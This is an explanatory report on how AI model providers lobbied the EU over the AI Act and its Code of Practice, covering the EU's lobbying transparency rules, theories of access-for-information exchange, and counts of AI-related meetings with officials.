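# Transparency of AI developers' lobbying on the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

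## The rules on general-purpose AI models and the records kept of EU lobbying

The European Union regulates general-purpose AI models through the 2024 AI Act and a voluntary Code of Practice. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The companies that develop them and place them on the EU market, called providers in the Act, lobbied on the law while the EU negotiated it and later helped shape the Code. People who want to trace that influence can use three public records: a register of lobbying organisations, the lists of meetings that officials and politicians publish, and the documents that EU institutions release on request.

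In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act. It argued that its general-purpose systems were not in themselves high-risk, the category with the heaviest duties short of a ban. The public could have learned almost nothing about this at the time, because lobbyists do not have to publish the papers they send, and sending a paper is not a meeting that officials could have published. The paper became public in June 2023, when TIME obtained it from the European Commission through a document request. The European Parliament had voted on its position on the Act a few days earlier.

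The Commission and the Parliament have since tightened their rules on meetings. The Commission has also rewritten its rules on document requests, a change critics see as a step backwards.

### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

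Every provider must write technical documentation on its model and give it to the authorities if they ask. It must give companies that build products on the model the information they need to understand what it can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used to train the model. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

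Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), and the Commission can also designate models. Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce the systemic risks they find; report serious incidents; and protect the models against theft and attack. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

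These duties take up only a few pages of the Act, which does not spell out how much testing is enough or what a risk assessment has to contain. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, fills in much of that detail. Providers that sign the Code can use it as evidence that they meet their duties, while others have to show this some other way. So companies with an interest in the rules had good reason to lobby over the Act and then again over the Code.

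The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Parliament, made up of elected members (MEPs), and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, each amended the proposal. The three then settled the final text in a closed negotiation called a trilogue. The Code did not go through this procedure. Its drafting was run by the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models and is part of the Commission, so the Commission's lobbying rules apply to it. The EU has already amended the Act once, through a package called the AI Omnibus. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the package added a ninth banned practice, with effect from December 2026.

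### The Transparency Register

The Transparency Register is a public database of organisations that try to influence EU policy. Its legal basis is the European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021), a binding deal between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The agreement's full title refers to a "mandatory transparency register", but the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines* describe registration as voluntary. The three institutions have committed to making certain kinds of access conditional on registration, and each decides which. A company has to register to meet a Commissioner, but one that only publishes open letters and pays for studies can stay out, although both activities count as lobbying under the agreement.

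The definition of lobbying is in fact broad. It takes in meetings, contributions to consultations, campaigns, position papers and commissioned research, wherever the work happens, as long as the aim is to influence EU policy or decisions. The gaps come from the list of exclusions. Several matter for AI:

- answers to a direct and specific request from an EU institution for factual information, data or expertise
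- advice to clients on how to comply with existing law
- unplanned encounters, and meetings that form part of an administrative procedure under EU law
- anything that the public authorities of Member States do
- anything that non-EU governments and their diplomats do, unless they work through an intermediary or an office without diplomatic status

The exclusion for expertise is probably the widest of these in practice. Officials writing rules for a new technology need to know how it works, and the people who know often work for the companies concerned. If an official asks a provider how it tests its models for dangerous capabilities, the answer does not count as lobbying, even though the provider's choice of what to explain may well affect the rule. The exclusion for governments also matters, because a company can ask a national ministry or a foreign embassy to make its case.

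An organisation that registers gives its name and address, the person in charge of its EU relations, an estimate of staff time spent on lobbying, its memberships and affiliations, and the EU laws and policies it tries to influence. The names of staff who hold access passes to the Parliament appear automatically. The entry therefore shows whether a provider has listed the AI Act among its targets and which trade associations it belongs to, but not what it wanted changed in the Act.

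Companies and trade associations also declare what they spend on EU lobbying, including consultants' fees, as a band rather than an exact sum. The lowest band is under €10,000. Bands are €100,000 wide between €100,000 and €1 million, €250,000 wide between €1 million and €3 million, and increasingly wide above that, up to a top band of €10 million or more. A company that spends €10 million and one that spends €30 million would declare the same band. Adding up the declared spending of several companies therefore gives a range.

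The figure is also an estimate, and it covers all of a company's EU lobbying in its last closed financial year. A provider's spending in the spring of 2025, when the Code was in its last drafts, would therefore appear only in an entry updated in 2026, after the 2025 accounts had closed. For a company like Google, which also has business with the EU over competition, privacy and copyright, no one outside can tell how much of the total went on AI. Corporate groups register once for all their subsidiaries, which avoids double counting but makes the total even harder to break down. They can also choose which office to list. Google appears in the Register as an Irish organisation, as Kergueno (2026) points out in *Who really has the EU's ear?*

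Consultancies and law firms make more useful declarations, listing each client, the revenue from that client (again in bands, with €1 million or more at the top) and the EU proposals they worked on for it. This is the closest the Register comes to linking money to a particular law. However, it covers only lobbying that a company has contracted out, and only the names of new clients appear until the financial year closes.

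Organisations without commercial interests, such as charities and think tanks, declare their total budget and their main types of funding. They must name a contributor only if it gave more than €10,000 and more than 10% of the budget. A think tank with a budget of €5 million could take €400,000 from a model provider and leave the provider's name out of its entry.

A secretariat of staff from the three institutions runs the Register day to day. A management board of the three Secretaries-General, the institutions' top civil servants, oversees it and is chaired by the Council in 2026. The secretariat screens every application, but registrants remain responsible for the accuracy of what they enter. Three of its officials, Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel (2025), reported in a presentation in *Transparency in European Public Affairs* that it did 3,536 checks on new applications and 4,441 on existing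 entries in 2024. By mid-November 2025 it had done over 6,000 checks on new applications and a little over 1,800 on existing entries, probably because the Commission's new rules, described below, brought in a rush of applicants. Existing entries, which outsiders consult most, therefore got far fewer checks than the year before.

Anyone can complain about a registrant, but they must identify themselves, provide evidence and file within a year of the alleged breach. The registrant then has 20 working days to reply. If the complaint is mainly about inaccurate information and the registrant corrects it in that time, the secretariat closes the case. In serious cases the secretariat can remove an organisation, bar it from registering again for up to two years and publish the fact. The agreement contains no fines. Removal hurts a company that needs to meet Commissioners, but a provider that understates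 its budget can avoid any penalty by correcting the figure within 20 working days of a complaint.

The agreement was due for review by July 2025 and was left unchanged at the working level. According to the Council of the European Union's June note, *Interinstitutional Agreement on a mandatory Transparency Register* (2025), national delegations thought the Register worked well and saw no need to revise the agreement. The management board had reached a similar view in May.

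### Published meetings

The Register shows who lobbies. For who met whom, the public depends on each institution's own rules, and these differ a great deal.

The Commission's rules on meetings with lobbyists are the strictest. In December 2024 it adopted two decisions that have applied since 1 January 2025. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* (2024) covers Commissioners and their private offices (cabinets), and *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) covers officials with management posts, from the Secretary-General down to heads of unit. Both groups may meet only registered lobbyists. Within two weeks of a meeting they must publish its date, place and subject, the names of the official and the organisation, and minutes recording the main points raised, the positions expressed and any conclusions.

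The old rules applied to about 400 people, according to The Good Lobby, a non-profit that campaigns on lobbying, and they did not require minutes. Kergueno, who works for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, says the rules now cover over 1,400 people. The EU negotiated the AI Act entirely under the old rules. The drafting of the Code began under the old rules in 2024 and ended under the new ones in 2025. If more AI meetings appear in the lists for 2025, some of the increase is due to better record-keeping.

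Even the new rules do not require staff below head of unit to publish anything, and the Commission only recommends that they check whether a lobbyist has registered. In the AI Office, that would include a technical specialist who discusses testing methods with a provider's staff. Daniel Freund, a Green MEP, welcomed the decisions but argued that the registration requirement should cover all staff who work on political matters. The decisions define a "meeting" as an arranged encounter, so emails and position papers fall outside them, and officials do not have to attach papers that a lobbyist hands over. The official's side writes the minutes, which have no required minimum length or level of detail.

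The exemptions mostly copy those of the Register. Meetings held because the Commission asked a company for data or expertise need no entry or minutes, and neither do meetings with national governments or the embassies of non-EU countries. If American companies persuade the US government to complain to the Commission about the AI Act, the resulting meeting can go unrecorded.

The published record also leaves out lobbyists' names, because the Commission treats them as personal data. An entry can show that a company attended a meeting but not whether it sent its chief executive, a junior policy officer or a former Commission employee. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, has told the Commission that it should bring back the option of asking lobbyists for permission to disclose their names, for instance when someone requests documents.

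Formal channels, meaning the procedures that the authorities set up to take input, have separate rules from private meetings. Organisations must register before they can sit on a Commission expert group, but in open public consultations the Commission only recommends that they give a registration number. The Commission is now revising its general guidance on how it prepares laws. The report *By Invitation Only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, October 2026) criticises the revision because it sets no registration, transparency or balance requirements for targeted consultations, to which the Commission invites selected participants.

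In the Parliament, only MEPs with a leading role on a file, such as committee chairs and rapporteurs (the members who steer a text through a committee), used to have to publish their meetings with lobbyists. The Parliament changed its rules in September 2023, when the AI Act was already in trilogue, and The Good Lobby reports that all MEPs and their assistants must now declare these meetings. Sources differ slightly on how binding the rules are. The Parliament's summary of the change uses "should" both for publishing meetings and for meeting only registered lobbyists, while Navarro and colleagues describe the first as an obligation and the second as a recommendation. The EU Transparency Register's website is consistent with their reading of the second. Its list of access conditions marks every measure that requires registration with an asterisk, and the rule on MEPs' meetings has none, so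 an MEP can meet a company that has never registered.

MEPs' entries have no minutes and can be hard to use. Members type in the organisation's name, and Kergueno found that only slightly over half use the official name from the Register. A search for one company can therefore miss meetings that an MEP logged under an abbreviation, and no one can reliably match the entries with budgets or countries.

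A decision by the European Parliament (2025) has imposed a similar duty on the Parliament's own managers since 1 September 2025. They may hold scheduled meetings with lobbyists only if the lobbyists are registered, and they must declare these meetings within 30 days, again without minutes. The Secretary-General can keep a meeting confidential if disclosure would endanger someone or for "other compelling reasons". Staff of the political groups, who often do much of the work on amendments, are covered only if their group opts in. Unlike the Commission's rules, the decision also requires managers to declare meetings with representatives of non-EU governments, as the rule for MEPs does.

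The Council publishes the least. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2021/929* (2021) requires lobbyists to register before they can meet the Secretary-General or a Director-General of the Council's secretariat, attend its briefings or speak at its public events. It does not require anyone to publish meetings. It also applies to the secretariat's officials, who do not decide on laws, and not to the ministers, ambassadors and attachés through whom national governments negotiate and decide on them. Member States have signed a political declaration on the Register, but it covers their ambassadors and deputies only around the time their country chairs the Council. A meeting between a provider and a ministry in Paris or Berlin is publicly recorded only if French or German rules require it.

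### Requests for documents

Regulation 1049/2001 lets any EU citizen, and any person or organisation based in the EU, request documents held by the Parliament, the Council or the Commission. These include papers that companies have sent in, and OpenAI's paper came to light through such a request. Of the three records, only these documents can show a lobbyist's arguments in the lobbyist's own words, but requesters have to know roughly what they are looking for.

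The institution has 15 working days to answer and can take another 15 if the request is large or complicated. If it refuses, the requester has 15 working days to ask for a review, called a confirmatory application, which in the Commission goes to the Secretary-General. The same time limits apply to the review, so a requester who is refused can wait about twelve weeks for a final answer even if the institution meets every deadline. The requester can then complain to the Ombudsman, whose recommendations are not binding, or sue in the EU's General Court for a binding ruling.

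Under the Regulation's exceptions, institutions must refuse access where disclosure would harm public security, defence, international relations, the EU's financial policy or someone's privacy. They must also refuse where it would harm a company's commercial interests, court proceedings, legal advice or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The same test applies to internal papers on a decision the institution has not yet made, except that the harm must be more serious. Where an exception covers only part of a document, the institution should release the rest.

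Providers can most easily invoke the commercial exception, and they get a chance to do so. Under detailed rules adopted in December 2024, the European Commission (2024) must consult the outside author of a document unless it is already clear whether the document can be released. The author gets at least five working days to respond. If the Commission decides to release the document against the author's explicit objection, it must wait ten more working days so that the author can go to court first. Member States have a stronger position, because when a government objects to the release of its own document and gives reasons under the exceptions, the Commission only checks whether those reasons are plausible on their face.

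Those rules replaced an older set, and several of the changes have drawn criticism. One article lists categories of documents that the Commission presumes would do harm if released. They include opinions of its Legal Service and files from procedures under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, two laws on large online platforms, "and comparable administrative procedures". The article does not name the AI Act, but it seems quite possible that the Commission will treat an AI Office investigation of a provider as a comparable procedure and so presume that releasing the file would do harm.

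Other provisions affect which records exist to be requested. Commission staff must register important information that is not short-lived, which under the rules excludes successive drafts of a document and informal exchanges between staff. The system deletes unregistered emails after six months. Staff should use text messages for important matters only where strictly necessary, and should set messaging apps according to the Commission's recommendations on disappearing messages. OpenAI's 2022 paper took nine months to come out. If an official received a similar paper by email today, judged it unimportant and did not register it, someone who requested it nine months later would probably be told that the Commission holds no such document.

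The New York Times asked the European Commission for text messages about vaccine purchases between its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the head of the drug company Pfizer. In 2025 the General Court annulled the Commission's refusal. ClientEarth (2025), an environmental law organisation, cites the ruling as proof of secrecy at the top of the EU. According to the Commission's *Statement by the Commission on the decision by the General Court*, the ruling means only that the Commission should have explained in more detail why it did not hold the messages, and its policy on which documents to register stands.

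In September 2025 ClientEarth asked the General Court to annul the December 2024 rules. It argues that they unlawfully block access to drafts, legal advice and officials' messages, and that the Commission cannot use its internal rules to narrow a right that the treaties guarantee. A group of civil society organisations, academics and a former Parliament official brought a separate complaint. The objection about drafts and legal advice is strong for laws still under negotiation, because that is when it would be most useful for outsiders to know who asked for what.

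Court cases are slow, however. In March 2026 the General Court ruled that the Commission should have given ClientEarth access to documents on the approval of a pesticide. The Commission had refused access in 2021, according to *EU Commission loses another court case over pesticide doc access* (Eccles and Brzeziński, 2026). The EU negotiated the whole AI Act in less time than passed between the refusal and the ruling.

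The same Regulation applies to the Council, which the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has also criticised. The Brussels Times' *EU Ombudswoman calls for overhaul of outdated public access to documents law* (2026) reports that between January 2025 and early October 2026 she received 20 complaints about the Council and opened eight inquiries. Most of the cases concerned transparency and access to documents. She wants the EU to update the Regulation, which dates from a time of paper files. Later in October 2026 PEN International joined media outlets and press freedom groups in a letter asking von der Leyen to improve journalists' access to Commission documents.

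## Why regulators give access in return for information

Political scientists often explain why officials meet lobbyists with the exchange theory of lobbying, the view that officials grant access to those who supply information or support that the officials need. This could explain why the officials who write the rules for AI models agree to meet the providers, even though they are short of time, many of them have to publish minutes of the meeting, and they know that the company will argue for its own interests. If the theory is right, the companies that know most about a technology will tend to get the most contact with its regulators, even if no one takes a bribe or breaks a rule.

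### Access goods

For the EU, the starting point is the "logic of access", which Bouwen (2002) set out in *Corporate Lobbying in the European Union*. He treats lobbying as a trade between organisations that depend on each other. Companies want to reach the people who make decisions, and the EU institutions want information that they lack the staff to gather. Bouwen calls this information an access good and distinguishes three kinds, with examples from banking:

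- expert knowledge, the technical know-how that officials need to understand a market, as when Barclays explains how capital rules work for commercial banks
- information about the European interest, meaning the combined needs of an industry across the EU, which the European Banking Federation can supply
- information about the domestic interest, meaning the combined needs of an industry in one country, which the Belgian Bankers Association can supply

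Even a large company's wishes do not amount to the European interest in this sense, because only its own people had a say in them. Associations combine many members' views, so they are better at supplying both kinds of information about interests. Firms are better at supplying expert knowledge because they work in the market every day. They can also answer faster, because a European association has to consult national associations, which have to consult their own members.

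The institutions need different goods because they do different jobs. The Commission drafts laws, so it most needs expert knowledge. The Parliament judges the drafts from a European point of view, and the governments in the Council defend national positions. Bouwen reasoned that each institution would be most open to whoever best supplied the good it needed most. He tested this in *A Comparative Study of Business Lobbying in the European Parliament* (2002) by interviewing 63 officials and politicians who dealt with financial services in 2000 and 2001. He asked them to rank the kinds of lobbyist they met by how useful and regular the contact was.

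| Institution | Good it needs most | Order of access Bouwen expected | Order the interviewees gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Expert knowledge | Firms, European associations, national associations | European associations, firms, national associations |
| Parliament | European interest | European associations, national associations, firms | The same |
| Council | Domestic interest | National associations and national champions, European associations, other firms | National associations, firms, European associations |

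The Parliament fitted the prediction, although European and national associations were almost level. The Council fitted it if the firms were national champions, meaning large companies focused on their home market. The prediction failed at the Commission, where 15 of the 22 officials Bouwen interviewed put European associations first and only six put firms first. He concluded that he had probably underestimated how much the Commission wants to know about the European interest. However, the overall gap between associations and firms was fairly small, and the rankings are officials' own accounts of whom they deal with. The Commission had formally recognised European associations as its preferred partners, so some officials may have answered in line with that policy.

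The result gives a model provider a reason to lobby the Commission both alone, as an expert, and through a trade association, as part of an industry. Bouwen concludes more generally that companies have to combine channels.

Some organisations can offer regulators far more information than others. In *Informational lobbying in the European Union*, Klüver (2011) counted the words that 2,696 interest groups sent to Commission consultations on 56 policy proposals. The average was 1,016 words, and the range was 41 to 14,632. She argues that the Commission relies on such material because it has too few staff for everything it has to draft, and she expects groups with more money and more specialised employees to send more. Word counts are a rough measure, since one page of test results may be more useful to an official than 50 pages of argument.

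Klüver (2013), in *Lobbying in the European Union*, concluded that the EU institutions trade influence for citizen support and economic power as well as information. She estimated each group's position from the wording of its submission, then compared it with the Commission's first proposal and with the final text to see whether the policy had moved closer to that position. The total supplied by a lobbying coalition, meaning all the groups on the same side of an issue whether or not they work together, was crucial to influence. A small provider on the same side as Google can therefore benefit from Google's economic power without ever speaking to Google, and a list of one company's meetings may reveal little about the pressure its side exerted.

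Voltolini, who reviewed the book, pointed out that it covers only groups that answered online consultations. The data leave out groups that rely on other kinds of contact, and these may matter most for studying informal lobbying. She also doubted whether the three goods are separate, since what officials learn about public support and economic interests is also information.

Access does not guarantee influence, and Bouwen regards it only as a necessary condition. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) compared the positions of over a thousand organisations on 70 laws that the Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010, and found that businesses were generally less successful than citizen groups. Businesses could still protect their interests when there was little conflict between groups or when the Parliament had a restricted role. The Parliament amended and voted on the AI Act but had no vote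 on the Code, so companies were probably better placed to protect their interests in the Code than in the Act.

A test on the AI Act itself did not support the theory. *Who has access?* (Kappert, 2023), a university thesis, used Transparency Register data to check whether several mechanisms from the literature explained who got access to the Commission and the Parliament over the Act, and confirmed none of them. The sample was small, and the institutions published far fewer meetings then than they do now, so this is weak evidence against the theory. There is also little evidence for it in AI policy.

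### Helping officials who already agree

Lobbyists spend much of their time with politicians who already support them. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, explain this with a model of the US Congress in which lobbyists help legislators pursue goals they already have, rather than changing their minds. Legislators care about many issues and have too little time and staff to work on all of them. A lobbyist who shares a legislator's goal can offer research, draft text and news of what other politicians are planning, so the legislator can do more to pursue it.

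Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant, which pays out only if the recipient spends money too. A lobbyist may offer a good idea for an amendment, for example, but someone in the legislator's office still has to drop other work to develop the details and find support. The legislator then makes more progress on the lobbyist's issue and less on another, perhaps one that no lobbyist was helping with.

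It follows that lobbyists should concentrate on their strongest allies, especially those with real power over the text, and mostly leave opponents and the undecided alone. Groups with no money for election campaigns should also be able to get access if their research is useful. The access that think tanks and consumer groups get is hard to explain with theories in which politicians sell votes for campaign money.

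The model concerns elected politicians, so it fits MEPs better than Commission officials, but officials are short of time too. An official who already worries that heavy testing duties will hurt European companies might welcome a detailed alternative from a provider, and a colleague who worries about dangerous models might welcome a detailed proposal from a safety organisation. The help changes neither official's mind, but the side with more staff will turn more of its ideas into usable text. Much of this help would leave no public trace, since a lobbyist can email a paragraph of draft text.

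### Rewards for accurate information

Lobbyists have reason to mislead officials. Broscheid and Coen (2006), in *Lobbying Systems in the European Union*, start from a lobbyist who makes the same recommendation whatever the facts are, which game theorists call babbling. Lobbyists will not volunteer information that damages their own case unless they are rewarded for it. In Broscheid and Coen's account, the reward is privileged access, which brings early news of policy and a chance to shape it. The Commission can take that access away if a rule based on a lobbyist's information turns out badly.

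This arrangement has two weaknesses. The Commission finds out only afterwards whether the information was good, and a lobbyist with a great deal at stake may accept losing access if it gets the rule it wants. Both apply to AI, because it may take years to discover that a testing standard was too weak, and rules on the most capable models could affect a provider's whole business.

Access also loses value as more lobbyists share it. Broscheid and Coen (2003) model this effect mathematically in *Insider and Outsider Lobbying of the European Commission*. In a crowded field, each lobbyist gets less of an official's time and has less to lose by giving officials useless information. The Commission can respond by setting up a forum with restricted membership, so that a seat is worth keeping.

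In their 2006 paper, they checked this against data on 21 Commission departments. They found that departments with more interest groups did have more forums. They had also expected more forums in technical, regulatory fields, where the Commission depends most on expertise, but found more in fields such as agriculture and research, where it mainly distributes money. They speculate that officials in regulatory fields may have informal ways of telling insiders from outsiders. If so, a regulator's list of forum members may not include the people with the best access to it.

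### Bribery and capture

According to exchange theory, Commission officials give companies access because they need information and support for their proposals to do their jobs. In models of vote buying, by contrast, a politician takes campaign money and does something in return that he or she would not otherwise have done. Hall and Deardorff point out that the sums are strangely small. In one study of American farm bills, farm groups raised their contributions in return for votes by only $180 in 1985 and $130 in 1990. Vote buying fits the Commission even less well, since its officials do not stand for election and have no campaigns to fund.

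Exchanging access for information can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public, but it doesn't have to. An official can learn from a company how its AI models work and then write a strict rule that the company dislikes. Groll and O'Halloran (2025), in *Delegation and Lobbying*, review mathematical models of lobbying and describe research in which agencies become partly captured because they have to move closer to the industry's preferences to get its information. They add that an agency that relies heavily on industry advice may in effect hand over part of its power to make rules.

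Groll and O'Halloran's own model contains an industry that wants no regulation and an agency that wants some. The agency proposes a rule, and the industry can then spend effort to weaken it. Lobbying costs the industry something and is also a burden for the agency, which would rather avoid the fight. If the legislature leaves the agency enough discretion, the final strictness of the rule is

*x* = *a* − *β* / 2*α*

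where *a* is the strictness the agency wants, *β* is the burden that lobbying places on the agency and *α* is the industry's cost of lobbying. Suppose that *a* is 10 and *α* is 1. If the burden *β* is 4, the rule ends up at 8 and the industry lobbies to get it there. If *β* is 20, the agency gives up at the start and the rule ends up at 0. The industry does not lobby at all in this second case, because it already has what it wants.

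Counting contacts between companies and officials can be a misleading way to measure influence. In the model, lobbying is absent exactly when the threat of it has worked completely. The pattern is less clear in practice, but a short list of meetings can mean either that a company did not care about a rule or that officials had already given way.

### What the AI Office needs from providers

The AI Office needed expert knowledge more than regulators usually do when it ran the drafting of the Code. Outside researchers can test a model once it is on the market, but they normally cannot see how the provider trained it, what internal tests showed, how earlier versions behaved or how much a safeguard costs to run. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, so the AI Office had few sources for this knowledge.

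While the code of practice was being drafted, the AI Office depended largely on what companies chose to tell it, because the Act's duties for providers did not yet apply and it could not demand the information. Academics and independent testing organisations also know a good deal about how to evaluate models, which limited this dependence. Their advice was most useful on what a good test looks like, and less useful on what providers already do and could afford to do.

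Providers could also offer something that is not on Bouwen's list, their signature on the code of practice. If the largest providers had refused to sign, the AI Office would have had to judge each company's own way of complying. Bouwen links access goods to the legitimacy of EU rules and to compliance with them, and a signature directly affects both. Civil society groups and authors could supply expertise and public support during the drafting, but they had no signature to offer because they do not provide models.

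A company shares its expertise bit by bit and cannot take it back, but it signs only when the text is finished, so its signature keeps its full bargaining value until the last draft. However, a provider that refuses to sign still has to obey the Act and gives up the easier way of showing that it complies. A threat not to sign is therefore more credible from a company that is confident it can satisfy the AI Office by other means.

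### Displacement or complementarity

The exchange theory supports two opposite predictions about what happens to companies' informal lobbying when a regulator gives them a formal role, such as a seat in a working group that comments on drafts.

One possibility is that a formal seat in the rule-making process displaces private lobbying. The seat gives companies the access they wanted and officials the information they needed, so both have less reason to arrange private meetings. Participation also takes up staff time, leaving less for private lobbying. A company with a valuable seat may also avoid private pressure that could damage its reputation with officials. On this view, a regulator that wants lobbying to be more visible should create more formal channels.

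The other is complementarity, in which a formal role leads to more informal lobbying. Participants see drafts early and know which sentences to object to. Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall note that lobbyists who shape a policy early see their preferences much better reflected in the resulting law. Participants also get to know the officials and drafters, and can follow up in private on points they would rather not raise in front of competitors or critics. Providers can also hint that they will not sign, which is easier in a private meeting than in a working group.

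Competition for seats can have a similar effect. Coen describes how businesses found that they had to broaden their political activity to get into the Commission's restricted forums. In Broscheid and Coen's data, a department with three more forums than another had about ten more interest groups in its field, measured around the average of 59. They suggest that forums may draw in outsiders who hope to become insiders. But a busy department will probably have more forums and more groups, and the data don't measure how often each group contacts officials. The result is compatible with complementarity but is far from proving it.

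Both predictions may hold at once for different officials. Albareda applies exchange theory to meetings with Commissioners, their political advisers and civil servants. He argues that meetings depend on the information and legitimacy each side wants and on how exposed the official is to the public. A working group on model testing could satisfy the AI Office's technical staff, while a Commissioner would still want to know whether the big companies will sign. Informal contact would then decrease for technical staff and increase for Commissioners. Only Commissioners, their cabinets and managers have to publish their meetings, so the public record would show the increase but not the decrease.

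### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider can spend staff days each month on informal lobbying over the Code. The first day is worth 12 points after costs, and each further day is worth 3 points less than the one before, because the provider makes its best arguments first. With no formal role, it stops at four days, when another day would be worth nothing.

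Now the provider also gets a seat in the drafting process, and days spent there lose value at the same rate. If the two channels do not affect each other, it spends four days on each. Suppose instead that each day in one channel takes a point off the value of a day in the other, perhaps because officials have already heard the arguments. The provider then spends three days on each, after which another day is worth 12 − 9 − 3 = 0. If each day instead adds a point, perhaps because working group drafts make private meetings more productive, it spends six days on each, after which another day is worth 12 − 18 + 6 = 0.

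| Situation | Formal days | Informal days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal role | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Seat, channels do not affect each other | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Seat, each channel lowers the value of the other | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Seat, each channel raises the value of the other | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The seat, the company and its costs are the same in the last two rows. Informal lobbying falls by a quarter when a day in one channel makes a day in the other worth less, and rises by half when it makes it worth more. Total lobbying rises in both cases, so even when the seat displaces some informal lobbying, officials may hear more from the company than before.

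The example assumes that the provider can add staff whenever it is worthwhile. A provider with only four days available would spend two on the seat and two on informal lobbying in every case. Its informal lobbying would halve even if the seat had made each private meeting more valuable. A small company could therefore appear to show displacement only because it is short of staff, while a company the size of Google could do more of both. The example also leaves out officials, who can turn down meetings, and the provider's rivals, whose private lobbying may push it to lobby privately too.

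## What counts of meetings and spending show

Most published figures on AI lobbying in the EU come from three non-profit groups that also campaign for stricter lobbying rules. Two of them, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Cologne, run LobbyFacts, a database that has collected the Transparency Register's entries every day since 2012, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). LobbyFacts is the main source on how budgets change because the Register does not keep old entries in the same way. The third, Transparency International EU, runs Integrity Watch, which collects the meeting records that officials and MEPs publish. The underlying data are official and anyone can check them, but the groups decide which meetings are about AI and which organisations count as corporate, and those decisions can change the results substantially.

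Academic studies are rarer. Kappert's thesis on access over the AI Act used Integrity Watch data and a small sample, and confirmed none of the mechanisms it tested. It relied on regression models, which estimate how access varies with an organisation's characteristics, and t-tests, which compare the averages of two groups. A cluster analysis, which sorts organisations by similarity, did suggest a different way of grouping them. The thesis compared organisations at one point in time, so it could not show whether a company got more meetings after hiring more lobbyists.

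### Meetings on AI in 2023

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published during the trilogue on the Act, contains the most detailed count of AI meetings. For the Parliament, it used data that Parltrack, a site that tracks the Parliament's work, had scraped on 12 October 2023. The data covered 51,846 meetings, 12,924 of them from 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory counted a meeting as an AI meeting if its title or related-files field mentioned AI in any language. It then sorted the lobbyists into academia, civil society, industry, trade associations and public bodies using public information, and left the category blank where it found none.

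The count included 277 AI meetings with MEPs in 2023, of which 185, or two-thirds, were with industry and trade associations, up from 56% in 2019 to 2022. Civil society's share fell from 13% to about 10%. Some of the shift may come from the stage the Act had reached, because the 2023 figures cover nine and a half months when the Parliament was settling its position, while the earlier figures cover four years that began well before the Commission had proposed a law.

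The count of 277 meetings is best read as a minimum, because the method probably missed many. It would not include a meeting about ChatGPT that an MEP logged as "digital policy". Parltrack also collected the data before the Parliament's wider duty to publish took effect, when only MEPs with a leading role on a file had to declare their meetings.

The 2023 data can be broken down by month and company. MEPs held 225 of the year's 277 meetings before the Parliament voted on its position in June. Meetings peaked at 67 in March, when the two lead MEPs proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven meetings that month, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each, so most of the meetings were with others. OpenAI, a newcomer, had seven meetings over the year.

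Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society, and one with academics and research institutes. Google had ten meetings with Commissioners and their cabinets. These meetings peaked in June and July, right after the Parliament settled its position.

### How 86% became 78%

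Late in 2023, Vranken wrote in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year had been with industry. This much-repeated figure is based on 84 meetings out of 97. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), the group Vranken works for, put the share for 2023 at 78%. It didn't give the number of meetings behind the new figure or explain the change.

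A longer counting period could explain the difference between 86% and 78%. If officials held 30 more AI meetings before the end of the year and half were with industry, industry's total would be 99 out of 127, or 78%. Those few weeks would have been unusually busy and balanced, which is possible because the trilogue ended in December. A change of definition could also explain the difference. Vranken's 86% is for "industry" and the later figure is for "corporate interests", which may not cover the same organisations. Moving eight of the 84 meetings into another category would lower the share to 78% with no new meetings.

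With so few meetings, each one accounts for about a percentage point, and some organisations are hard to classify. Kergueno (2025), in *New data, more corporate access?*, notes that the World Economic Forum, known for its yearly gathering of business leaders in Davos, labels itself an NGO. Anyone relying on the Register's labels would count a meeting with it as civil society access.

The corporate share of meetings also depends on the unit of counting. Integrity Watch records a meeting once for each organisation that attends. If an official meets four companies and one NGO together, and then one NGO alone, companies account for four of the six entries. If each meeting is counted once, the corporate share could be anywhere from zero to half, depending on how the mixed meeting is classified.

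Either figure for business's share of the Commission's AI meetings in 2023 is close to what earlier studies found for its meetings on digital policy as a whole. Transparency International EU's *Sunny Silicon Valley* put the corporate share of high-level meetings on digital issues at roughly 82% between November 2014 and November 2018. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech takes EU lobby spending to an all time high* (2021) put industry's share at 75% of the 270 meetings that senior Commission officials had held on digital files since November 2019.

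### Why the share can be high without favouritism

The published lists record meetings that took place but not requests that officials turned down. If companies send six requests for every one from civil society, and officials accept half of each, industry will have six of every seven meetings (86%) even though officials treated both sides alike.

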